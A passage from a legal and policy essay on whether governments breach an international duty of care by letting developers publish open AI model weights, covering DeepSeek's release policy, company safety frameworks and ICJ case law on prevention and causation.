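Kestrel passes the ordinary evaluation in three areas, but its hacking score puts it in L2. DeepSeek must determine whether, for example, a ransomware gang with a copy of Kestrel could cross the red line for cyberattacks. It might retrain the model without the exercises that taught it to build exploits, or offer hosted access for some months before releasing the weights. If the committee then approves the release, the model card published with the weights must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for release.

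The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a few weeks of specialised training would raise Kestrel's biology score from 45 to 72. An attacker could then turn the published model, which is in L1, into one in L3. OpenAI found such a gap when it retrained gpt-oss. Press accounts describe DeepSeek's test as switching off the filters, which would not reveal the gap. To find it, DeepSeek would have to retrain Kestrel and, for a fair comparison, the strongest open-weight model.

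A model's tier can also depend on which test is used. Z.ai's own figures would have put GLM-5.3 in L3 for finding software flaws but in L2 for exploiting them. A cautious company would use the higher tier, particularly when one skill leads to the other.

Kestrel's tier can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival published an open model with a hacking score of 65, Kestrel would fall from L2 to L1, and DeepSeek would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. This may be reasonable if Kestrel then adds little risk, but it means the strictest checks apply to the first dangerous model and not to the ones that follow. The cumulative estimate could correct for this, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so no one can tell in advance how much accumulated risk would be too much.

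The policy would not have held back DeepSeek's latest model, V4 Pro. Concordia AI found it less capable than the leading open models in every area it tested, which suggests a rating of L1 in each.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. 刘 reports that they come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they can invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that evaluate models are meant to be independent of those that release them, but insiders make the final decision, and some of them work on the products whose release they could delay. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. For an L3 model, the public would therefore have to trust that the margin existed.

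A day after DeepSeek posted the policy, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but gave no reason. DeepSeek may only be revising it. Even so, the disappearance illustrates why a government cannot meet its own duty by relying on a company's promise. The document is still good evidence that a leading open-weight developer considers such checks workable, but much weaker evidence that anyone will carry them out.

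### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia and Z.ai designed their framework for any developer whose open-weight models approach the frontier, and DeepSeek appears to have drawn on it. According to the framework, open weights allow customisable defences that "reduce dependence on any single point of failure". DeepSeek's summary makes this point in nearly the same words, so the two documents should not count as independent evidence of what Chinese developers think reasonable. Concordia also helped to write the red lines that DeepSeek uses and tested V4 Pro for a fee. Much of this practice therefore depends on one organisation's judgement.

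The framework is stricter on testing than the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy. It calls worst-case evaluation under hostile fine-tuning necessary before release and says auditors need full access to the weights. It distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who copy a published trick to groups with money and computing power comparable to the developer's. The developer should assess what the strongest of these could get out of the model. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, tools or release method, such as a move from hosted access to open download.

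The results put a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, suspend it. If later evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the framework leaves the response to the wider community of hosts, users and defenders.

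DeepSeek's policy also sets stricter requirements at lower levels of capability. The framework reserves outside audits and its most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Models that match the frontier need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below it need only lighter measures. Open models have generally trailed closed ones by months, so very few would reach the top level. DeepSeek requires additional analysis once a model matches the strongest open one, and presumes against publishing a model that matches the closed frontier. DeepSeek's design is better for limiting harm to other states, because the first downloadable copy of an ability matters even if monitored models have had it for half a year.

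The framework also omits loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. DeepSeek and the EU's Code both include it. The omission is defensible under a marginal-risk standard, but it needs regular review because a developer cannot shut down a copy of the model on someone else's machine.

### When a rival releases something riskier

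Some American companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

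Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, its own addition to the risk might be small. It promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

Meta wrote its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 partly with open release in mind, and it built a comparison with other models into the risk threshold. The framework classed a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, meaning that people could not bring about the outcome without that model. A model that several others could replace would therefore not be classed as critical.

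These clauses suit hosted models better than open ones. A company that relaxes its filters after a rival's release can tighten them again if the rival withdraws its model or the company misjudged the danger, but it cannot recall weights it published for the same reason. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would be hard to meet for a model that added noticeably to what people could already download.

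The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule compares a new model with a reference model whose risks appear acceptable, so a careless rival gives a company no reason to test less. The American clauses, and the lowest tier of DeepSeek's policy, allow comparison with a model that may itself be dangerous. Under the American clauses, one reckless release can therefore lower the standard for others, which is why OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level matters.

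### What developers disclose

A policy is evidence of practice only if developers follow it, and outsiders mostly have to judge this from what companies publish. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted the safety results published with 857 Chinese model releases. The count measures disclosure and cannot show how much developers tested in private, since a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because the results would help attackers or embarrass the company.

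Timing can also distort a count, since an assessment may appear months after the release, as Concordia's report on V4 Pro did. Many releases are presumably small models or variants of earlier ones, for which a full safety report would make little sense. For legal purposes, it would be more useful to count how many of the strongest models had tests of dangerous capabilities published by the day of release.

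Governments can learn about tests that a count of publications misses. The European Commission, for example, can demand a developer's unpublished test results. A state trying to prove that its neighbour was careless can treat missing publications as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof that nobody tested the model.

### Is there a common minimum?

| Instrument | Force | Testing before open release | How other models count |
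|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Adversarial tests that allow for hostile fine-tuning; usually outside evaluators | A similarly safe model can avoid outside testing |
| DeepSeek's policy | Company policy, since removed from its website | Four risk areas, without server filters | A stronger open model puts the new one in the lowest tier |
| Concordia and Z.ai framework | Voluntary guidance | Worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning | Effort depends on distance from the closed frontier |
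| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Company policy | Tests for severe risks; for gpt-oss, hostile fine-tuning too | A riskier rival can justify weaker safeguards |

Despite the political differences between developers and regulators, each of these instruments requires or recommends that developers test whether a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before they release it, and each allows that a model may be too dangerous to publish. The three that specifically address open weights or release methods also recognise that safeguards on a server do not protect a downloaded model. A court could therefore treat pre-release testing with those safeguards removed as an accepted practice among leading developers, and would have good grounds to reject a government's claim that such testing was unknown, impractical or ruinously expensive.

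More demanding precautions have less support. The EU's Code and the Concordia framework cover hostile fine-tuning as well as the removal of filters, and OpenAI has run a hostile fine-tuning test, but DeepSeek's published commitment appears to cover only the removal of filters. Outside testing before release is expected in Europe, with exceptions, and optional almost everywhere else. DeepSeek's committee must consider staged release but need not choose it. No instrument requires every release to have a safeguard that survives modification.

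Agreement among states is much weaker. The EU imposes binding duties and can investigate developers. US federal policy relies on voluntary review and is mainly concerned with dependence on Chinese models. China regulates services, supports open weights and has promised broader safety legislation. The EU's binding rules alone are not enough state practice to create a customary duty specific to AI, and the EU did not adopt the AI Act to comply with the no-harm rule. The case for testing still has to rest mainly on the general duty of care, though current practice is evidence that testing is an available precaution.

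None of these instruments requires notifying other countries as a precaution. A developer may owe the European Commission a report, and DeepSeek's committee must record its reasons, but neither has to warn a government outside the EU whose hospitals or power companies a new model could help someone attack. The 2001 articles and the ICJ's climate opinion support such a duty far more clearly than current AI practice does. The lack of a custom among developers would not excuse a state that failed to act, just as it did not excuse the tug owners without radios.

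## Whether similar models abroad excuse a release

A government that left out a precaution may argue that the precaution would have changed nothing, because criminals could already download a similar model from another country. This is the availability argument. It has five steps:

1. A similar model is available abroad.
2. People who want to do harm would use that model if the developer here kept its own private.
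3. The release therefore adds no significant risk.
4. A reasonable state need not impose a restriction that is costly and futile.
5. A state that allows the release therefore does not breach its duty of due diligence.

A government can investigate whether a similar model exists and whether criminals would use it. Step 4 is a legal claim with a good deal of truth in it. Due diligence requires reasonable means, and a court that asks whether a safeguard would have been effective must consider evidence that it would not have been.

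Even if every step of the argument holds, it may excuse a state for letting a developer publish the weights but can't excuse it for failing to test them, because only a test can show that the two models are similar. Likewise, Costa Rica had to assess the risk of its road even though nobody proved that the road did significant harm.

### The fear of losing to Chinese models

American officials can add that withholding a model may make matters worse. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, argues that foreign governments and companies may not invest in their own models if they can use American ones. Wide use of American models would also help the United States set global norms for AI.

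Chinese models have since become popular in America. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, so the true share may be higher.

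In *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, Johnson (2026) quotes the president's view that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" David Sacks, a presidential adviser, has argued that China and other countries would not face the restrictions that critics want for American laboratories. Both men were defending light regulation in general, but their reasoning could easily be extended to the release of particular weights.

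The strongest form of the argument concerns a case in which the US government makes a developer withhold a model while people can download an equally capable Chinese one. Criminals would use the Chinese model, so the restriction would prevent no attacks. Law-abiding companies in America, Brazil and Kenya would use it too, and would come to depend on a model whose safeguards American officials cannot influence. American developers would lose customers, as well as outside researchers who might have helped to make their next model safer. The restriction would do harm without any benefit, and it might even leave the world with less safe models.

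The concern is legitimate, and article 10 of the 2001 articles on prevention allows a government to count the economic advantages of a release. But an airline that wants a model for customer service does not need one that can also help with a pathogen, so a developer can compete for most of the market with a version that lacks the dangerous ability. Most precautions would also leave the model on the market. During a 90-day delay, for example, customers can use it through hosted access. Uren's remedy is for the United States to build up its own open-weight models, and it could test them as it does so.

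Publication also has strategic disadvantages for the country that allows it. NTIA warned that rival states could use American weights in military and intelligence work, and so partly get around American limits on chip exports. It did not know how large either effect was. If someone uses a published model to attack a country's hospitals, the harm is no smaller because the model came from the leader in AI.

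### Is the foreign model really similar?

Two models can pose similar risks of one kind of harm and very different risks of another. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at finding known software flaws but far better at building exploits. A government that looked only at the flaw-finding results would have thought the release added little risk.

A model's price can matter as much as its capability. Johnson reports that cheaper Chinese models can sometimes outperform more powerful ones because users can afford to have them process far more text on each task. Testers should therefore compare what an attacker could achieve with each model for the same money, as well as in the same number of attempts.

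Hardware requirements and language also affect who can use a model. A model that runs on a laptop or writes convincing Indonesian may let fraudsters in Jakarta do things they couldn't do before, even if an equally capable model already exists abroad.

A difference in licence matters less to criminals than a difference in hardware or language, because criminals will ignore the licence. If the foreign model's licence forbids commercial use and the new model's allows it, the release helps honest companies a lot but gives criminals almost nothing new. A difference in licence is therefore a fairly good reason to allow a release, whereas a difference in hardware or language increases both the benefits and the danger.

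National borders do little to limit who can get a model once its weights are public. NTIA pointed out that a country that banned open models would have to block foreign websites to keep its people from downloading them. This supports the availability argument, because someone in Nairobi can download a model from a server in Hangzhou or Paris about as easily as one from California.

A model expected soon is not yet available, and its developer may delay it, keep it private, or remove the dangerous ability first. The forecast often comes from a company that wants permission to publish its own model, and even if the forecast is correct, criminals could use the company's model in the meantime. Frequent releases in 2026 have made such forecasts more believable. But a government that relied on one would need at least an announced date, test results for the expected model, and some reason to think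 that its developer was not waiting for the weights under review.

### Would criminals switch?

People won't necessarily use a substitute just because it exists. NTIA reported that OpenAI had found hackers linked to foreign governments using its hosted models for cyber operations. The agency noted that attackers might use closed models even when open ones are available. The hackers may have found the hosted models better or more convenient.

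The example partly supports the availability argument because it shows that attackers have more than one source of help. But OpenAI and Microsoft were able to use monitoring to disrupt the operations, and OpenAI told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

Popularity can also make one of two equally capable models more useful to criminals. If thousands of programmers adopt a model, some will publish smaller versions, copies that don't refuse harmful requests, and software that connects it to hacking tools. A foreign model with the same test scores but few users will have fewer of these. A government cannot measure the effect exactly before release, but it can look at what happened to the developer's previous model.

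If the new model were withheld, some criminals would use the foreign one instead, but others would accomplish less. Releasing the new model therefore adds some risk. Under the International Law Commission's low threshold, even a small increase in the chance of an epidemic could count as significant.

### Serbia's plea of powerlessness

Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia. In 2007 the ICJ found that the massacre was genocide but that the killers had not acted as Serbia's agents or under its control. It still held, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

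The authorities in Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs and must have known of the serious risk. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), they did nothing and claimed to be powerless, which the Court found hard to reconcile with their influence. For the Court, it was enough that Serbia had means of trying to stop the massacre and "manifestly refrained from using them". It did not require proof that Serbia could have succeeded.

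In paragraph 430 of the judgment, the Court rejected the futility defence. It held that even if a state proves that all the means reasonably at its disposal would have failed, this is irrelevant to whether it breached its duty to prevent genocide. The Court reasoned that such a claim is usually hard to prove, and that several states, each doing its duty, might together have prevented a genocide that none of them could have stopped alone.

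The point about combined efforts is the stronger objection to the availability argument. A government relies on other governments' failure to act when it permits a dangerous release because developers elsewhere will publish similar models. If every state with a leading developer required proper precautions, there might be no similar model available.

However, the Court did not require useless gestures. It spoke of measures that "might have contributed to preventing the genocide", so a measure that could not have helped, even alongside the efforts of others, seems to fall outside the duty. The judgment therefore rules out the defence that a precaution would not have been enough by itself, but leaves room for the defence that it could not have contributed at all. (The Court also treated compensation as a separate question from breach.)

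### Small shares and substitute suppliers

Greenhouse gases raise a similar problem, because almost any single source makes little difference to the climate. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ says that conduct can trigger the duty of prevention even if it is "environmentally insignificant in isolation". States must assess the possible cumulative effects of the activities they allow, and the duty still applies when each state's share of the harm is hard to identify. The Court added that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if the act causes no damage.

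The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) had already rejected the small-share defence in *Urgenda*, a case that an environmental foundation brought against the Dutch government. The government was working towards an EU target of cutting emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, and the court upheld an order for a 25% cut.

According to *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, a case summary by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the Dutch government argued that its contribution to world emissions was negligible. The court replied that accepting this defence would damage global efforts, since every country could use it. The court relied partly on the no-harm principle, but recognised that the duty could not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

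The Dutch government also made a substitution argument, claiming that stricter limits would lead companies to move their pollution abroad. An appeal court in The Hague rejected the argument in 2018 because the government had not substantiated it.

*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), an Australian case, dealt more fully with substitute suppliers. The company wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine near the town of Gloucester in New South Wales. It argued that blocking the mine would not help the climate because steelmakers would buy coal from other mines instead. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found that the company had not shown this would happen. He also reasoned that a harmful project does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might do the same harm. Preston refused the mine, though partly because of its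 effects on the landscape and the local community.

The availability argument can succeed in court when the judge accepts the evidence for it. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal let stand a finding that power stations would burn as much coal whether or not a particular mine went ahead, so stopping the mine would not reduce emissions. In the Dutch and New South Wales cases, by contrast, part of the defence failed for lack of evidence.

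### How far these cases apply to weights

A government defending a release could object that none of these cases concerned anything like a computer file. The ICJ said its 2007 ruling was limited to the Genocide Convention and did not lay down a general law of prevention. *Urgenda* was a human rights case in a national court, and the Gloucester judge was deciding a planning application. The ICJ also described climate risk as distinct, because activities in every state contribute to it.

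The legal part of this objection is not very strong. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ cited paragraph 430 of the 2007 judgment when it explained that due diligence depends on a state's circumstances and its ability to influence events. The court was not ruling on futility there, but it would be odd if the paragraph's account of due diligence applied to climate change while its treatment of a common excuse applied only to genocide.

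The more important difference is factual. Every emitter adds to the harm because a second tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much as the first, but a second copy of the same model may add nothing, since a criminal needs only one. The climate cases therefore fit a true duplicate badly, though they do fit a series of models that are each slightly better or cheaper than the last, because those additions accumulate.

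Governments that cooperate can still reduce next year's emissions, but they cannot make everyone delete a model people have already downloaded. The ICJ's point about combined efforts therefore applies fully to unpublished models but has very little force for those already in circulation.

So whether a precaution would have been futile still matters to what is reasonable, but a court should judge this by what the government knew at the time of release. It should ask whether the precaution might have helped prevent harm, alone or together with reasonable precautions by others. A state that approved a model without testing it could not avoid responsibility by discovering afterwards that a rival had published something equally dangerous the week before.

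### When each state cites the other

Suppose developers in two countries, Northland and Southland, each have an unpublished model that could help criminals cause 100 deaths a year. The models are equally useful, so criminals need only one of them. The total number of deaths then depends on both governments:

| | Southland withholds | Southland publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Northland withholds | 0 | 100 |
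| Northland publishes | 100 | 100 |

If Northland expects Southland to publish, it can conclude that its own release adds no deaths, since 100 people will die each year either way. Southland can reason the same way about Northland. Both publish, 100 people die each year, and each government can cite the other's model as proof that its own release did no harm. Each government's forecast was correct only because the other had made the same forecast.

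The United States and China could easily end up using each other's models to excuse their own releases. American officials already cite Chinese laboratories as a reason for light regulation, and Chinese officials could respond by citing gpt-oss or the White House's plan to promote American open models. The two sides could then take turns publishing models a little more dangerous than the other's latest, each describing the difference as negligible.

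The ICJ's approach to shared responsibility makes this a weak defence against a third country. In the climate opinion, the Court said that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of any state that has committed a wrongful act, without having to pursue all of them. If Kenya suffered an attack, it could complain about Northland's carelessness even if Southland had been just as careless. Southland would be in a worse position to complain, because article 10 takes into account the standards that the affected state applies to its own comparable activities.

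The climate opinion also discusses a duty to cooperate, which is directly relevant to the two governments' forecasts. States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts towards "appropriate forms of collective action". Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* highlights a declaration in which Judge Nolte reasoned that treaties help states fulfil their customary duties when each state's action may depend on what others will do. Northland is in this position because it would withhold its model if it could count on Southland to do the same.

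Cooperation on open weights could start with much less than a treaty. Northland could tell Southland which dangerous ability it had found and when its developer hoped to publish, and propose that both countries wait until they had tested the models and software firms had fixed the worst flaws. It could also propose a shared danger threshold. If Southland refused and published anyway, Northland would have a much better excuse for releasing its own model than if it had never asked.

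Distrust is the obvious obstacle to an agreement, since neither government can see what the other's laboratories are doing. But a promise not to publish is unusually easy to check, because publication is public. If Southland broke the agreement, Northland would find out at once and could publish its own model the next day, putting it only hours behind. A country that keeps an arms treaty, by contrast, may not discover for years that the other side has been cheating. Secret leaks would be harder to trace, and an agreement would need to say what happens after one.

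The argument for this duty is stronger than its legal basis. The ICJ has described cooperation to protect the environment as a duty under customary law, but it has not extended that duty to AI. Article 4 of the 2001 articles calls for good-faith cooperation to prevent harm across borders, though the articles may not cover model weights directly. A court could still treat a failure to consult as evidence of poor diligence, because a reasonable government would ask about a neighbour's plans if it thought its own decision depended on them.

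Refusing to cooperate might also affect the burden of proof. The ICJ said that a state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate with their members has "the full burden of demonstrating" that it complies with customary law. Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden. A modest reversal would make sense for open weights. A government that cites foreign models to excuse a release should have to prove that they are similar and that criminals would use them, because it is making the claim and its developer holds much of the evidence.

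### Five releases

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model called Merlin. Government testers have found that Merlin could give serious help with attacks on other countries if its refusals were removed, and no safeguard in the weights reliably prevents this. Whether models abroad excuse the release depends on what those models are and how people can get them.

The excuse is strongest if a model equal to Merlin has been public abroad for several months, tests of modified copies show the same abilities in every risk area, and the two models cost about the same to run. The government may then allow publication, because withholding Merlin would deny its benefits to researchers and companies without keeping its abilities from criminals, and joint action by states could not recall the foreign weights. The government must still have done the tests beforehand.

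This result could change if the foreign developer published its model by mistake yesterday and hosting sites are removing it, because only a few people may have a copy. Publishing Merlin would defeat a recall that might have reduced the harm, so the government should wait to see whether the recall works.

If an equally capable foreign model is only expected, it does not excuse releasing Merlin. The government should delay the release, offer hosted access and use the time to warn other countries and repair software. If the foreign model really is a week away, the developer loses only about a week and some sales, and the government can reconsider once the model appears. If the forecast is wrong, the delay has prevented a release that could not have been undone, of a dangerous model that nobody else was about to publish.

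The developer may answer that being first matters because programmers tend to stay with the model they learned to use. Losing those programmers to a competitor is a real commercial loss. It could justify a shorter delay if the danger is moderate, but it would be a poor reason to risk helping someone start an epidemic.

The excuse should usually fail as well if the equivalent foreign model is available only as a hosted service. The government should count the help that criminals already get by evading that model's filters. But the foreign provider can still cut them off, and nobody could take back a copy of Merlin once it was published.

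An exception is possible where the foreign provider has no effective filters and does not monitor its users. Testers might then find that criminals get almost as much help from the hosted model as they would from Merlin. But the provider or its government could tighten access later, and the two governments should discuss that before either treats the lack of safeguards as permanent. If a model could help cause mass deaths, a temporary weakness in another provider's service would not be enough to justify releasing it permanently.

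Suppose next that Merlin matches the best foreign open-weight model in biology, chemistry and manipulation but is clearly better at hacking. The government may treat the foreign model as a reason to allow release when it assesses the three areas where Merlin adds nothing. It must not average the four results, because equal scores in those areas do not reduce the added risk of cyberattacks. It should require the same precautions against cyberattacks as if Merlin were the first model of its kind. The developer could remove the extra training that produced the hacking ability, or delay the release while software firms fix the flaws that Merlin can exploit.

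A difference of a point or two in test scores may only be noise, and a government that treated every such difference as a new danger would block ordinary progress. Governments should instead ask whether Merlin makes an attack possible, or much cheaper, for people who could not carry one out before. They should also compare Merlin with open models from a year or two earlier, so that they notice when small differences add up.

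If the United States cited similar Chinese models as a reason to allow another American release, it may be citing competition that American technology helped to produce. NTIA cited evidence that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models of similar performance. Hosted access can also help competitors through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Johnson reports that the US government has accused Chinese companies of "systematic" distillation.

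If people can already download a foreign model equal to Merlin, withholding Merlin prevents nothing, whatever the foreign model's origin. The government may therefore allow Merlin's later release on the same terms as if the foreign developer had worked alone. But if the government expects that developer to match Merlin only by studying Merlin's weights, the expected model is not an independent substitute and does not excuse the release.

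The state also remains answerable for the earlier release if it failed to take due care at the time. International law has long been reluctant to let a state profit from its own wrong. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that a state could not rely on the other side's failure to take a step that its own illegal act had prevented. A careless government should likewise not be able to use the result of its first breach as the baseline for judging its conduct as a whole. If the state took the care that an informed observer would have expected at the time, it committed no breach, and later imitation abroad does not create one.

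Government support for open weights makes the excuse less convincing. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a commentary on the climate opinions, notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights expects states to make public money for polluting activities conditional on compliance with national climate rules. A government that subsidised a series of open models could similarly have made its funding conditional on testing. If it did not, and then used each release to justify approving the next, a court should examine the series as a single policy and ask what precautions a reasonable state would have required at the start.

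## Compensation when another model would have done the same harm

Suppose a ransomware gang uses an open-weight model from Northland to shut down hospitals in Kenya, causing $90 million of damage. Northland's government let the developer publish the model untested. Assuming that the no-harm rule covers model weights, Northland has broken its duty of care. But an equally capable model from Southland was already public, and the gang could have used that one. Kenya can still ask a court to declare that Northland broke the law, but it will find it much harder to recover the $90 million. The argument that another model was available has far more force against a claim for compensation than against a finding of breach.

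According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, a claimant must prove causation only when it asks for reparation, which means making good the damage. The usual measure comes from the 1928 *Chorzów Factory* case, in which the ICJ's predecessor held that reparation must restore the situation that would probably have existed without the illegal act. Marginal risk is measured against the same kind of baseline. If the gang would have attacked the hospitals anyway, Northland can argue that there is nothing to restore.

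### A breach without compensation

Bosnia won its case over Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica genocide but received no money. Whether Serbia could have stopped the massacre did not matter to the finding of breach, but the ICJ (2007, para. 462) held that it was "directly relevant" to compensation. Compensation required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the injury, so the Court had to be able to conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty.

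The Court could not conclude this because the evidence did not show that Serbia's influence would have been enough. By 13 votes to 2, the judges refused compensation and held that declaring the breach was appropriate satisfaction, which is the form of reparation for injuries that money does not cover.

Under the same test, Kenya would have to show that the attack would have failed, or never begun, if Northland had met its obligations. Kenya probably could not show this, because the attackers could have downloaded Southland's model instead.

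The comparison depends on what Northland should have done. If its only breach was to skip the tests, and tests would have shown that its model added no risk beyond that of Southland's, a careful government might still have allowed the release, in which case the gang would have had the same model. Kenya would have a much better claim if Southland's model did not yet exist, tests would have led a careful government to delay the release by 90 days, and the gang struck 40 days after the actual release.

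### Harm with several causes

Uganda tried to use the Srebrenica judgment to avoid paying for its part in the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ICJ had found in 2005 that Uganda used force illegally and occupied the Congolese district of Ituri. At the reparations stage, Uganda argued that other armed groups would have done the same damage in Ituri regardless of what Uganda did. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), the Court rejected the comparison because the Srebrenica case had not involved an occupation. An occupying power must protect the population even from rebels acting independently. Uganda therefore had to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure to do so.

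Outside Ituri, Congo still bore the ordinary burden of proof. A state that publishes a model is closer to Uganda's position outside Ituri, since it does not control the place where the gang works. Kenya could reply that Northland controlled the release and, by skipping the tests, prevented anyone from knowing what the model added at the time. Congo made a similar complaint about evidence that disappeared during the occupation. However, the Court reversed the burden in Ituri because of Uganda's duties as an occupier, so Kenya could not count on the same treatment.

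The judgment also helps Kenya. The ICJ held that a state does not escape all reparation merely because its conduct was one of several causes. It added that the required causal link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

But the claimant still has to connect the state to particular losses. Congo asked for 45% of all the war damage on its territory, a figure meant to match the share of the country under Ugandan influence, and the Court found no basis for it in law or fact. The Court also rejected Congo's claim of $5 billion for damage to its economy as a whole, for lack of a causal link, according to CounterVortex's *ICJ*. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* puts the final award at $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments. By the same reasoning, Kenya could not demand 30% of its national cybercrime losses just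 because Northland's models accounted for 30% of downloads.

In the climate opinion, the Court said a claimant must show first that climate change contributed to an event, such as a flood, and then how far a particular state is responsible for the damage. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for such diffuse harm, but it also declined to presume causation, as other governments wanted.

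Kenya could follow the same order in its claim, first establishing whether AI made the attack possible or worse and then whose model was responsible. Climate scientists can often complete the first step using long records of temperature and rainfall. Investigators of AI-assisted attacks have no comparable record and would have to work from the traces of each attack. The Court called its causal standard flexible enough for climate change but did not say how much less certainty it would accept.

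### Two fires

The test in the Srebrenica case is a strict version of what lawyers call "but for" causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the wrongful act. The "but for" test usually works well, but it gives an absurd result when either of two wrongful acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which meet and burn down a farmhouse that either fire alone would have destroyed. Because the house would still have burned down if only one of them had been careful, the test implies that neither person caused the loss.

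The NESS test avoids this result. Under it, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. The first fire, the wind and the dry timber were together enough to destroy the house, but the wind and timber alone were not. The first fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second.

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), consider the "but for" test unhelpful when several actors each do enough to cause the same harm. They recommend asking instead whether each actor's conduct was sufficient to cause it. Their example is two air forces that bomb the same hospital at the same time. The principles are a group of scholars' interpretation of the law and do not bind any court. Plakokefalos, a member of the group, had earlier described causation in international law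 as unclear, especially where several causes would each have been enough (*Causation in the Law of State Responsibility and the Problem of Overdetermination*, 2015).

The attack in Kenya differs from the two fires because both fires burned, whereas the gang ran Northland's model and not Southland's. Southland is more like a second person standing nearby with an unlit match.

Northland's model is still a cause under the NESS test. The gang, the model and the hospitals' unpatched software were together enough to cause the damage, and the other two would not have been enough without the model. Southland's model played no part in the attack. It matters under the "but for" test only because that test depends on what the gang would have done without Northland's model.

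| What happened | Would Kenya have escaped the harm without Northland's release? | Was Northland's model a cause under the NESS test? |
|---|---|---|
| The gang used Northland's model when an equal one from Southland was already public | No | Yes |
| The gang used Northland's model six months before Southland's came out | Probably, at least for those six months | Yes |
| The gang used Southland's model although Northland's was also public | No | No |
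| The gang needed both models, each for a different step | Yes | Yes |
| Two gangs, one with each model, wiped the same servers at the same moment | No | Yes |

Kenya's claim is strong under either test when Southland's model came out after the attack. There is some authority for compensating harm caused by haste, which would help Kenya if Northland objected that its release only brought forward an attack that was going to happen anyway. In the *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1930, Portugal claimed for livestock and equipment it lost partly because a German attack on one of its colonies had forced it into a hurried counter-offensive. Nollkaemper and colleagues recount that the tribunal attributed the damage to the combined effect of Germany's aggression and Portugal's haste. A release that gives hospitals six months less to repair their software could cause similar harm.

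### Which test should decide the case?

When an equivalent model was already public, the two tests lead to opposite results. The ICJ's 2007 judgment favours Northland. So does the *Chorzów* formula, because Kenya's hospitals would probably have suffered the same damage without Northland's release.

This result is fair if Southland took proper care before allowing its own model's release. In that case, the hospitals would have faced the same danger even if every state had met its obligations, so compensation from Northland would leave Kenya better off than full compliance would have.

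It is much harder to defend if Southland was careless too. Each government could then escape payment by pointing to the other's model, and victims would be worse off when two states were careless than when only one was. If due care would have kept both models private, the gang would have had neither had both states taken it. A court could reasonably disregard a substitute that was available only because another state had broken its duty. But the ICJ does not appear to have adopted such a rule, and the *Chorzów* formula removes only the act of the state being sued from the hypothetical, so Kenya would be asking the Court to develop the law.

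Nollkaemper and colleagues offer some support for that development. They imagine 15 states whose pollution is enough to wipe out a marine species, and five more that pollute the same sea. The five states' pollution was not needed to wipe out the species, but it could have been if some of the first 15 had polluted less. They argue that the five should share responsibility, because a state should not escape it "simply because others have already contributed to the same injury". Because all 20 states did pollute the sea, the example is closer to a year-long wave of attacks in which criminals used many models from several countries than to a single attack in which Southland's model went unused.

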